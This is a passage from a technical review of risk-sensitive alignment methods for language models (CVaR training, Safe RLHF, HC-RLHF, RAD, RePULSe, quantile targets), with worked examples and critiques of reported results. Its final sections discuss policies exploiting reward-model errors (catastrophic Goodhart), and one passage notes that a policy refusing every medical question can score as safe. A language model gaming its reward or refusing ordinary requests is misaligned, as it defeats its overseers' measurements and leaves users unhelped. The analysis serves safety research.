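Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and testing used the levels in between. The scores below come from a safety task covering 19 types of harm. Each score is the CVaR of a cost model's harm rating with the sign reversed, so higher is safer.

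| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned policy | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single policy nearly matched models trained separately for each level. On this task, a language model that had not supplied the training scores preferred the outputs of the separately trained models in 52–56% of comparisons.

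The large gap between the models trained at risk levels 0.1 and 0.9 is surprising, because all risk levels share the same ideal policy under this objective. The gap must come from limited capacity, incomplete training or approximations in the algorithm, so it may be smaller for larger models trained for longer.

The film-review results are harder to trust. Each score there is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. For the model trained at 0.9, the paper reports averages of 0.29 for the worst 20% and 0.89 for the worst 80%. But an average of 0.29 for the worst 20% limits the average for the worst 80% to at most 0.82, so the two figures cannot both come from the same set of outputs.

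The paper also proves that if the policy is nearly optimal at the trained levels, its error at the levels between them grows at most in proportion to the spacing. The proof does not cover levels below the trained range, and the lowest trained level was 10%. Risky's CVaR is −18.2 at 10% but −200 at 1%.

### Risk-sensitive preference games

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to win comparisons against an opponent, usually a copy of the policy. Each output's payoff is its average probability of beating the opponent's responses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces that average with CVaR or an entropic risk measure.

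Suppose output A has a 60% chance of beating each of five opposing responses. Output B has a 75% chance against four of them and no chance against the fifth. Both average 60%, but in the worst 20% of match-ups A still has a 60% chance and B has none, so a risk-sensitive policy selects A.

Horwitz and colleagues proved that training with the changed payoff still needs only one model playing against itself. The two players' payoffs might no longer add up to a constant, which could have required a separate model for each player and much more computation, but the game keeps enough of its constant-sum structure to avoid this. With a strong enough KL penalty, training converges to a unique equilibrium.

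However, the main version of the method applies the risk measure to the opponent's responses and takes an ordinary average over the policy's own outputs. Risky's disasters can therefore lower its payoff by at most one percentage point, as with an ordinary win rate. Nearly any output beats a disaster from the opponent, so the opponent's disasters fall in the favourable part of the payoff distribution. The method rewards outputs that do well against strong responses, which is different from penalising rare failures. The framework also allows risk measures over prompts, annotators or types of harm, and some experiments cover groups of prompts.

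Horwitz and colleagues tested policies on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for preference and safety. A response won only if a language model preferred it and a cost model rated it safer. They averaged results against eight opponents and reported the worst prompts in each of four groups. One group contained prompts whose preference and safety labels disagreed.

| Training | Win rate on worst 12.5% of conflict prompts | Change on worst 25% |
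|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 33.8 ± 9.7% | baseline |
| Entropic, level 5 | 37.1 ± 8.6% | +3.4 points |
| Entropic, level 10 | 40.3 ± 8.9% | +6.4 points |
| CVaR at 25% | 37.2 ± 8.9% | +1.7 points |
| CVaR at 12.5% | 34.2 ± 9.0% | +0.8 points |
| Entropic, level 5, different optimiser | 34.1 ± 7.0% | −1.5 points |

The worst 12.5% of 100 samples is only 12 or 13, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Targeting a smaller tail did not help either. CVaR at 12.5% did worse than CVaR at 25%, even on the worst 12.5% of prompts.

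Seven of the 20 changes the paper reports for the worst 25% are negative, which contradicts its claim that risk-sensitive training consistently improved the tail. The five methods gained an average of 4.7 points on randomly chosen prompts and 2.2 on conflict prompts, where the paper says the gains were largest. The entropic method at level 10 is more promising, since it improved all four groups by 3.1 to 6.6 points.

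Risk-sensitive policies also gave more consistent results. The variance in win rate between responses to the same prompt was about three to five times lower than for the fine-tuned starting model. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring policy spread, but win rates cannot show how bad the worst responses were.

### Sampling failures on purpose

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues address the problem of failures that never appear in a batch. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce outputs that the main policy might plausibly give and that the reward model scores badly. The target distribution for this second model is proportional to

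π(y | x) × e^(−b r(x, y))

where b controls how strongly it favours low scores. For Risky with b = 0.02, the disaster would make up 36% of samples instead of 1%. The second model only approximates this target, so the researchers reweight its samples to correct for the difference.

Each training step combines an ordinary reinforcement-learning update with one that lowers the probability of the sampled failures. The second model keeps learning as the policy changes. Its training loss encourages it to cover many kinds of failure, because if it found only one kind, the policy would not be trained against the others.

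The first experiment used a problem small enough to calculate exact probabilities. DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens, and an output counted as bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary training quickly reduced the probability of a bad output, then barely reduced it further. RePULSe continued to a much lower probability with nearly the same average reward.

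The researchers then used two chat models, one with 135 million parameters and up to 20 tokens per output, the other with 1 billion parameters and up to 100 tokens. They trained both on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Because RePULSe samples from two models, they gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many policy updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs, although for the smaller model only at low failure rates. In a test with ten prompts, it also appeared to make the policies more resistant to automated attacks.

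These results are encouraging, but both the training and the evaluation depend on the reward model. RePULSe uses the reward model's scores to find failures, and the researchers counted an output as bad only if it scored below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger. They chose these cut-offs by reading examples and accepted that some bad outputs would score above them. If the reward model gives a wrong dose a high score, the training won't target that error and the evaluation won't count it.

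The advantage also depends on training for long enough. With weaker KL penalties, RePULSe trained for two passes through the data did much worse than ordinary methods trained for four. A policy that already fails rarely may give the second model too few examples to learn from. The researchers have not tested the method on large models.

A developer could also have raters label the second model's outputs as part of the enriched pairs described earlier, which would improve the reward model where it has the least data. The developer would need to guard the second model carefully, since it is trained to produce harmful text.

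### What theory guarantees for preference labels

The methods above start with a reward model, a classifier or a judge. In *RA-PbRL* (risk-aware preference-based reinforcement learning), Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can learn a risk-averse policy from pairwise preferences alone.

In each episode, the algorithm runs two policies, observes one trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions) from each, and receives a label marking which trajectory is preferred. The probability that a trajectory is preferred is a known increasing function, such as the Bradley-Terry formula, of its total reward minus the other's. Total reward lies between 0 and 1 and is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights.

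The algorithm estimates the weights and the environment's behaviour, and keeps every policy that could still be the best given the uncertainty in those estimates. It then runs the two of these policies whose values could differ most, because comparing them is likely to be informative.

The paper covers two kinds of risk. Static risk is CVaR applied once, to the distribution of total reward. Nested risk is CVaR applied at every step, which is more cautious. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 50% chance of going wrong, and the reward is 1 with no mistakes, 0.5 with one and 0 with two. Static CVaR at 50% is 0.25. Nested CVaR at 50% is 0, because it counts only the worse half of outcomes at each step.

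For static CVaR, the regret over K episodes is at most of order

(1/α) × (S²AH^1.5 + d) × √K

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and d the number of reward features. The average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so the policies approach the best possible CVaR. Reducing α from 20% to 5% makes the bound four times larger, and it takes 16 times as many episodes to bring the average back down. For nested risk, the bound also worsens when some states or features are hard to reach, and the researchers show that this is unavoidable in some problems.

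This proof shows that pairwise labels can be enough to control tail risk, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The algorithm is given the exact link between reward and choice, so it can recover the distances between rewards, which labels alone may not determine. Rewards are also limited to between 0 and 1, which avoids near-certain preferences. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, even the worst trajectory would beat the best one 27% of the time, so the labels would contain plenty of information about the size of the gap. Raters would prefer Risky's disaster to a good answer far less often than that.

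The source of risk also differs. RA-PbRL considers only deterministic policies, so all the randomness comes from the environment, whereas a language model's answers to a single prompt vary because of the model's own sampling. The RA-PbRL experiments used simulated preferences rather than human raters, in a four-state task and a robot-control task.

### The developer chooses the attitude to risk

In all these methods, the developer chooses α, λ or a similar setting. The labels do not determine it, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two policies even when every score is known. If Risky's failure scored −10, its CVaR would be 2 − 0.12/α for any α of at least 1%, which is higher than Steady's only when α is above 12%. With the entropic measure, the ranking would switch at a λ of about 0.3.

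Liu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general procedure for choosing α. Developers in other fields often follow regulations or compare several values, and studies of energy systems commonly use values from 0.1 to 0.01. One alternative is to estimate α from people's choices between risky options, such as policies described to them.

When users can set the risk level, the person who chooses a higher α may not be the one who suffers from a failure. Liu, Wu and colleagues recommend that developers of medical, legal and emergency services allow only a tested range and record the levels people choose.

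### Costs of training on the tail

A worst-20% update gives zero weight to both a score of 1 and a score of 5, so it doesn't encourage the policy to turn an adequate answer into a good one. Average quality fell little in the experiments, but most of them rewarded harmlessness or positive sentiment, where avoiding bad outputs is most of the task. The loss could be larger for medical questions. Steady might be a policy that refuses every medical question, and its CVaR would still be higher than that of a policy that is usually helpful.

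Estimates of the tail are also unstable. If a developer draws 20 outputs from Risky and uses the lowest to estimate CVaR at 5%, the estimate is 2 about 82% of the time and −200 otherwise, whereas the true value is −38.4. Horwitz and colleagues show that risk estimates from small samples can also be biased, and that more training does not remove this bias. In a simulated game with 15 samples per estimate, their correction for the entropic measure reduced the remaining error about fiftyfold. The correction cannot account for a kind of failure that never appears in the samples.

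Finally, errors in the lowest scores matter much more than in ordinary training. If a reward model scores the worst 5% of outputs 10 points too low, the average falls by 0.5 but CVaR at 5% falls by 10. The reward model can also give harmless outputs the lowest scores. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful and the reward model scores another 4%, all harmless, equally low. Four-fifths of the outputs in a worst-5% update would then be harmless, and training might mainly teach the policy to avoid whatever style the reward model scores too low. A developer can check for this with little effort by having people read a sample of the lowest-scoring outputs before training on them.

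## Constraining the distribution of harm during training

If a single score combines everything that raters dislike, training on the outputs with the lowest scores can treat a hesitant answer like a dangerous one. Developers can avoid this by asking raters about harm separately and fitting a second model to their answers. Training then maximises helpfulness while keeping harm within a limit. These methods limit different features of the distribution of harm, which determines whether they can control rare failures.

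### Safe RLHF and the limit on average cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard version. It follows the annotation scheme of BeaverTails, a public dataset of safety labels. A rater first marks each answer as safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. The rater then ranks answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, where a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

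Separate questions also made raters more consistent. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model C, which gives more harmful outputs higher numbers, so the dangerous tail is now the upper one. Its loss for a pair of answers is

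−log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁ × C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ × C(better))

where "worse" means more harmful, and s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two compare each answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero.

Comparisons alone leave an unknown constant in the costs for each prompt. The safe-or-unsafe labels remove this constant, so a developer can pool costs from different prompts. But a high cost means only that raters almost always mark the answer unsafe, not that the harm is severe. A mild but unmistakable insult could get as high a cost as instructions for making a bomb.

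Ideally, no output would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ −d

where the developer chooses d. During training, the policy maximises reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is within it. This worked better than any of seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100.

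The researchers put a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model through three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, they added prompts designed to provoke failures. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop is strong evidence that the method makes harmful answers less common, but it doesn't show how bad the remaining ones were. The paper's plots of cost don't show policy spread, because they use a single answer per prompt, generated by always choosing the most probable next token.

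### Two policies with the same average cost

We can turn the scores of Steady and Risky into costs by reversing their signs. Steady's output always costs −1, and Risky's good output costs −2. If Risky's failure costs 98, both policies have an average cost of −1:

0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × 98 = −1

Risky and Steady have the same average cost, so any limit on average cost allows both policies or rejects both. But the worst 5% of Risky's outputs have an average cost of 18, compared with −1 for Steady.

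Risky meets the limit because its ordinary answers are slightly safer than Steady's, which offsets its disastrous failure. If training lowered the cost of those ordinary answers to −3, the failure could have a cost of 197 and the average would still be −1. A policy can therefore offset a worse failure by making safe answers safer, although the added safety may benefit no one.

Dai and colleagues describe d, which sets the limit on average cost, as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but a limit on the average controls that probability only loosely. Even if no output could have a cost below −10, an average of −1 would allow nearly 90% of outputs to be slightly harmful, with costs just above zero.

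*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this limit the expected safety constraint and lists later methods that use it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from the same limit on average cost, although it balances reward and cost during generation, without changing the model's weights.

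### A high-confidence limit on the average

A developer has to estimate the average cost from a sample, so an unsafe policy could appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They hold back some prompts from training, sample the finished policy's answers to them, and calculate

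average cost + t × (standard deviation of costs) / √m

where m is the number of test answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the result is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. With t set for 90% confidence, the chance of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

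The guarantee still concerns an average. With 4,000 test answers, the margin for Risky would be about 0.2, so Risky would easily pass a limit of 0. More test answers would shrink the margin further, until the test barely distinguished Risky from Steady.

Training uses a stricter condition, average cost plus K standard deviations, to make the policy more likely to pass the test. K depends on the sizes of the training batch and the test set. For a batch of 64 and a test set of 4,000, the paper's settings give a K of about 0.7. Risky would then have a value of about 5.8 and fail, as long as the training samples included its disaster. So HC-RLHF discourages spread in costs during training, but it guarantees nothing about spread afterwards. The standard deviation also penalises unusually harmless answers.

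The guarantee assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which may not hold when disasters are rare. If Risky's failure cost 298, its average cost would be 1, above a limit of 0. But 100 test answers would have a 37% chance of containing no failures. Every answer would then cost −2 and Risky would pass, even though the developer asked for an error rate of 10%. According to the paper, Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption if costs have known upper and lower limits. The guarantee also requires prompts in use to resemble those in training.

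In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe policy, which is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials do not show that the test can stop an unsafe policy. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits, Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless on 46 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

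HC-RLHF also drops the safe-or-unsafe terms from the cost model's loss. The model's zero point then depends on how training sets the scale, which makes it hard to say what a limit of 0 means.

### RAD compares costs at every quantile

Chittepu and colleagues proposed a different constraint in 2026, called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. The ideal is first-order dominance by the new policy. Since this is hard to enforce directly, RAD measures a gap:

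gap = average over q of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0)

Here Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and training requires the gap to be at least κ, a number that the developer chooses.

Suppose five outputs from the reference policy have costs of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 7, and five from the new policy have costs of −6, −5, −4, −1 and 9. If we pair them from lowest to highest, the new policy's costs are lower by 4, 4, 4 and 2 in the first four pairs and higher by 2 in the last. The gap counts only the improvements, so it is 14/5 = 2.8. The reverse gap counts only the deteriorations, so it is 2/5 = 0.4. The difference between the two gaps, 2.4, is the fall in average cost.

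If the new policy's worst output had a cost of 900 instead of 9, the gap would still be 2.8. In general, the gap is at least as large as the fall in average cost, so RAD with equal weights is easier to satisfy than a matching limit on the average, whereas a developer would want a tail constraint to be harder to satisfy.

RAD's guarantee therefore needs a further condition. If the reverse gap is zero, the average cost falls by at least κ. The researchers expect the reverse gap to approach zero as training converges, but they report only the difference between the two gaps. A developer can check the condition by sorting a large sample of costs from each policy and comparing the two sorted lists rank by rank.

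RAD pools the costs from all prompts, so even full dominance does not mean that every topic became safer. Suppose half the prompts are medical and half are about weapons. The reference policy's answers have a cost of 5 on medical prompts and 10 on weapons prompts, while the new policy's answers have costs of 9 and 4. The sorted costs improve from 5 and 10 to 4 and 9, but the medical answers are worse.

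### Giving the tail more weight

To control the tail, a developer can multiply the gap at each quantile by a weight w(q). If the reverse gap under the same weights is zero, the weighted average cost falls by at least κ. When the weights never decrease towards more harmful quantiles, this average is called a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst 10% gives CVaR at 10%. In the example above, putting all the weight on the worst fifth of outputs would give a gap of 0 and a reverse gap of 2, so the new policy would fail.

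The researchers also tried weights that rise gradually across the distribution, and value at risk (VaR), which is a single quantile and not a spectral measure.

| Weighting | Formula for w(q) | Weight on the worst 10% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 10% |
| Linear | 2q | 19% |
| Power | 3q² | 27% |
| Exponential | 3e^(3q) / (e³ − 1) | 27% |
| CVaR | 10 above the 90% quantile, otherwise 0 | 100% |
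| VaR | a narrow peak at the 90% quantile | not applicable |

The seventh weighting, Wang, comes from insurance pricing and also rises towards the tail.

### Optimal transport and the training update

To train on the gap, RAD treats it as an optimal-transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the lowest total penalty. Here, the new policy's costs are turned into the reference policy's. Raising a cost by one unit adds a penalty of 1, and lowering it adds none. Pairing the two policies' costs in sorted order is one way to reach the lowest total penalty, which equals the gap.

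Small changes in the costs can abruptly change which plan has the lowest total cost, so the researchers add a small bonus for plans that spread probability over many pairings. Sinkhorn iteration then finds the best plan by repeatedly rescaling a table of pairings. The result varies smoothly with the costs, so the researchers can calculate how the gap responds to a small change in each quantile.

For a given multiplier λ, the policy update gives each output its usual reward, including the KL penalty, plus

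λ × sum of gᵢ over the quantiles qᵢ at or above the output's cost

where gᵢ is how fast the gap grows as the quantile qᵢ falls. An output that costs more than every qᵢ gets no bonus, whether it costs 10 or 1,000. The update therefore depends on the output's rank among the policy's costs and not on how harmful it is. This comes from an approximation, because the exact formula also divides by the density of outputs near each quantile, which the researchers leave out. Outputs are sparse in the tail, so the omission weakens the update most where it matters most.

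Using ranks helps when the cost model comes from pairwise labels, because errors in the distances between costs do not directly affect the bonus, though they could still affect κ and λ.

### What the RAD experiment found

The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails comparisons. The researchers set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10, since the reference policy's average cost was about zero. They trained with three random seeds and compared the results on BeaverTails test prompts and on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers to each HarmBench prompt was less harmful.

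| RAD weighting | Safe outputs on BeaverTails | HarmBench win against Safe RLHF | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92 ± 5% | 38.0 ± 6.9% | 22.2 ± 15.0% | 39.8 ± 8.4% |
| Linear | 94 ± 3% | 34.2 ± 2.8% | 37.0 ± 12.8% | 28.9 ± 13.4% |
| Wang | 96 ± 0% | 24.7 ± 1.7% | 49.7 ± 7.4% | 25.5 ± 8.1% |
| Power | 96 ± 1% | 30.4 ± 2.0% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 20.7 ± 2.7% |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1% | 28.0 ± 6.1% | 52.2 ± 7.0% | 19.9 ± 2.2% |
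| CVaR | 97 ± 0% | 28.6 ± 7.8% | 46.5 ± 2.1% | 24.9 ± 6.6% |
| VaR | 88 ± 10% | 39.6 ± 10.6% | 28.6 ± 16.8% | 31.8 ± 9.7% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds. Safe RLHF produced 93% safe outputs, with almost no variation across seeds, compared with 55% for the starting model. The CVaR, Wang, power and exponential versions beat Safe RLHF by more than the spread across seeds, but the uniform, linear and VaR versions did not clearly differ from it. The trained cost model classified outputs as safe or unsafe, so this measure misses any harm that the cost model misses.

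On HarmBench, only the power version had a clear advantage, winning about 10 percentage points more often than it lost. The exponential version's 8-point advantage was only slightly larger than the spread in its win rate. The other differences, including the CVaR version's 4 points, were within the variation between seeds.

The costs themselves are the best evidence about the tail. The reported figures imply that the CVaR version reduced the average cost of the worst 10% of outputs about 1.7 times as much as Safe RLHF did, and the average cost of all outputs about 92% as much. Both differences are well outside the spread across seeds, so the weighting traded some reduction in the average for a larger reduction in the tail, as intended.

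The VaR version reduced average cost only about half as much as Safe RLHF did, with large variation between seeds, and did no better on the quantile it targeted. The linear version also showed no clear gain on its own measure.

The CVaR, VaR and linear versions scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, as measured by the reward model, while the others scored about the same. The power and exponential weightings therefore look like the better starting point for a general assistant. A developer of a medical product might accept the CVaR version's loss of helpfulness, but the worst 10% is still a broad tail, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs would make up only 1% of it.

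### Setting a target at one quantile

A developer may want to meet a specific standard, such as keeping seriously insecure code below 1% of outputs. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes quantile-guided alignment, which lets the user specify an improvement at any chosen quantile. The user can set several targets at once, on one reward or several, and the method enforces them by adding terms to the ordinary reward.

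A quantile target can be built into a reward because it is equivalent to a limit on a probability. Requiring the 5% quantile of scores to be at least 0 means allowing at most about 5% of outputs to score below 0. Training can enforce this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every output that scores below 0, and adjusting the penalty until the share of such outputs is 5%. If the share is currently 8% and β = 1, a penalty of only about 0.5 lowers it to 5% under the ideal policy.

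The researchers tested their method on conversation and code generation. They report significantly better quality in the targeted tails with overall performance maintained.

Quantile targets suit pairwise labels because they depend only on how outputs rank. A developer could set the threshold at a barely acceptable answer, as in the earlier method of estimating failure rates, and require that at most 1% of the policy's outputs be worse. But a target at 5% doesn't limit how bad the worst 5% can be. Adding targets at 1% and 0.1% would help, but each takes about five to ten times as many samples to estimate as the one before.

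### Risk-aware stepwise alignment

The methods so far measure risk over whole outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, apply a risk measure at each token instead. Their method, RSA, builds on *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which showed that a developer can train for helpfulness first and safety second. For a fixed λ, the ideal policy under Safe RLHF is proportional to

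π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) × e^(−λC(x, y)/β)

Training for helpfulness produces the first exponential, and further training for safety, with the helpful model as the new reference policy, produces the second. Both steps can use DPO, so the developer doesn't need separate reward and cost models.

RSA adds to the DPO loss a term that measures how far the policy has moved from its reference at each token. With an ordinary average over possible next tokens, this term would be a KL divergence. RSA replaces the average with CVaR or the entropic risk measure, as *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) had already done for a single set of preferences, so that large shifts in a token's probability count for more.

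The extra term does not directly limit rare harmful outputs. It has some connection to safety, because DPO uses a change in log-probability as a proxy for the value that the labels imply. But a dangerous answer can consist entirely of ordinary tokens, none of which shows a large shift.

The paper proves that an idealised version of the algorithm keeps cost within the limit at every step. The practical version sets a deliberately large safety weight by hand. It then averages the parameters of the helpful model and the safety-trained model, in a ratio that the developer chooses. The proof does not cover this averaging. (The paper's formula for the final policy also makes costlier outputs more likely, which has the wrong sign given the objective it starts from.)

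Zhang and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, starting from the same kind of Alpaca model as Safe RLHF. DeepSeek-R1 scored the answers to 129 helpfulness prompts and 83 prompts designed to provoke harm. RSA gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF or the earlier stepwise method, and its harmlessness scores varied less. The researchers take this as evidence that RSA suppresses rare, severe harms, but 83 answers are too few to tell, because they would have only an 8% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

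The researchers also used R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of multi-turn interactions. Recall is the share of unsafe records the model flags, and specificity is the share of safe records it does not flag. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged records that are unsafe.

| Model | F1 | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.0% | 64.0% | 39.7% |
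| Earlier stepwise method | 62.5% | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| RSA with entropic risk | 68.7% | 91.0% | 30.8% |
| RSA with CVaR | 68.8% | 81.0% | 49.1% |

These percentages imply a test set of 200 unsafe records and 214 safe ones. A model that flagged every record would have an F1 of 65.1%, higher than the earlier method's and not far below RSA's. The CVaR version's higher specificity is therefore more impressive than its F1. But recognising unsafe behaviour is a different skill from avoiding it, so the test provides little evidence about the tail of the model's own outputs.

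### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Labels | Set by hand | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness and harm comparisons, plus safe-or-unsafe labels | Limit on average cost | No formal guarantee |
| HC-RLHF | Helpfulness and harm comparisons | Limit on average cost, confidence level, two scaling factors | Average cost is within the limit, with the chosen confidence |
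| RAD | Helpfulness and harm comparisons | Required gap κ and quantile weights | Weighted cost falls by at least κ if the weighted reverse gap is zero |
| Quantile-guided alignment | Whatever trains a reward for each quality | Quantiles and target improvements | The constraints cover only the chosen quantiles |
| RSA | Helpfulness and harm comparisons | Risk measure and level, safety weight, mixing ratio | An idealised version meets its cost limit |

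For a developer worried about rare failures, RAD with a tail-heavy weighting has the best evidence so far, though that evidence comes from one small model. A quantile target makes sense when the developer can say what counts as unacceptable but not how bad each failure is. The developer can add HC-RLHF's safety test to any of these methods. To limit how often severe failures occur, the developer could also replace the cost in that test with 1 for a severe failure and 0 for anything else. The t-test would be unreliable for such rare events, so this version would need an exact binomial bound.

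All of these guarantees concern modelled harm, which is learned from pairwise labels. A model trained only on comparisons would give the failure that raters notice half the time a harm score just 0.85 higher than an ordinary answer's. If ordinary answers score −2, the failure would score −1.15 and count as safe. It could then become much more common without pushing the average score or any quantile above a limit of 0.

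Safe-or-unsafe labels would help here. If half of the raters marked the failure as unsafe, those labels alone would put its cost at 0, the border between safe and unsafe. HC-RLHF and RAD both trained their cost models without these labels, but a developer can easily add them back. A separate label for answers that could cause serious injury would also give the scale a fixed point further into the tail.

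## Checking the tail of a trained policy

After training, a developer can draw a large sample from the policy, score it with the reward model and calculate CVaR. A good result shows that the policy avoids outputs with low scores. Whether it also avoids harmful outputs depends on how accurate the scores are. Reward models are least reliable at the extremes, where labels are sparse and scores are largely extrapolated.

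### Testing a policy with its own reward model

Suppose a policy fails 1% of the time and its other answers all score 2. The reward model gives nine-tenths of the failures their true score of −200, but scores the remaining tenth at 2. Training removes the failures with low scores and leaves the others, so the policy still fails about 0.1% of the time. Its CVaR at 5%, calculated from the reward model's scores, is now 2, but the true figure is about −2.

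The reward model detected 90% of the failures before training but none of those that remain afterward, so a developer who measured its accuracy on the original policy's outputs would be far too optimistic about the new policy.

Training can also add failures, because it favours whatever the reward model overrates. If a kind of failure scores 5, the policy will produce it more often, and a developer who reads only the lowest-scoring outputs will never see it, so it helps to read some of the highest-scoring ones too. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found errors among high-scoring answers to maths and science questions whose answers can be checked. For each question, they sampled up to 1,024 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, the scores of the chosen answers kept rising, but accuracy first rose and then typically fell.

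A scorer that played no part in training provides better evidence than one that did, such as the cost model behind much of RAD's evaluation. But a second reward model fitted to similar labels may miss similar errors, such as a wrong dose that raters consistently overlooked. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead checks the tail of a reward model against labelled outcomes. That takes more work, but the scores alone cannot show which of them are wrong.

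### Heavy-tailed reward error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. It shows that the KL penalty can fail to contain reward-model errors when very large ones are too common. This can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

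Suppose the reference policy's scores exceed any t above 1 with probability 1/t³. Training can then raise the average score by a given amount with less KL divergence from the reference policy if the gain comes from more extreme scores. If training raises the chance of exceeding 100 from one in a million to 1%, the average rises by about 1.5 and the divergence is 0.08. If it instead raises the chance of exceeding 10,000 from one in a trillion to 1 in 10,000, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.002.

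The trick does not work with a light tail. If the chance of exceeding t were e^−t, the same two changes would each raise the average by about 1, with divergences of 0.94 and 1.0.

Kwa and colleagues proved that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is on average no better than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when people optimise for it. Such a policy can also carry tail risk. If the outputs that score above 100 are disasters worth −200, then producing them 1% of the time turns a good policy into Risky, with a KL divergence of 0.08.

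The theorem shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training will produce them. The researchers think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and divergence, which may still improve true quality. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target.

They also proved a reassuring result. If quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. But independence probably fails in practice, and it is not enough for errors to average zero. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large errors, in both directions, on middling ones. The highest scores will then mostly belong to middling outputs, so selecting for them never raises quality past the top of the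 middling range. (The paper says that quality returns to its original average, but its own example gives the top of the range.)

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by using two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, for a KL divergence of about 13. This is decent evidence that these two models do not have heavy tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the models' errors could be heavy-tailed even if their scores are not.

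### Later work on reward tails

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that open reward models still tend to look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they created them by raising a small reward model's scores to a high power, which preserves their order. They trained policies on the altered scores and evaluated them with a stronger reward model not used in training. Under a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the training reward generally kept rising.

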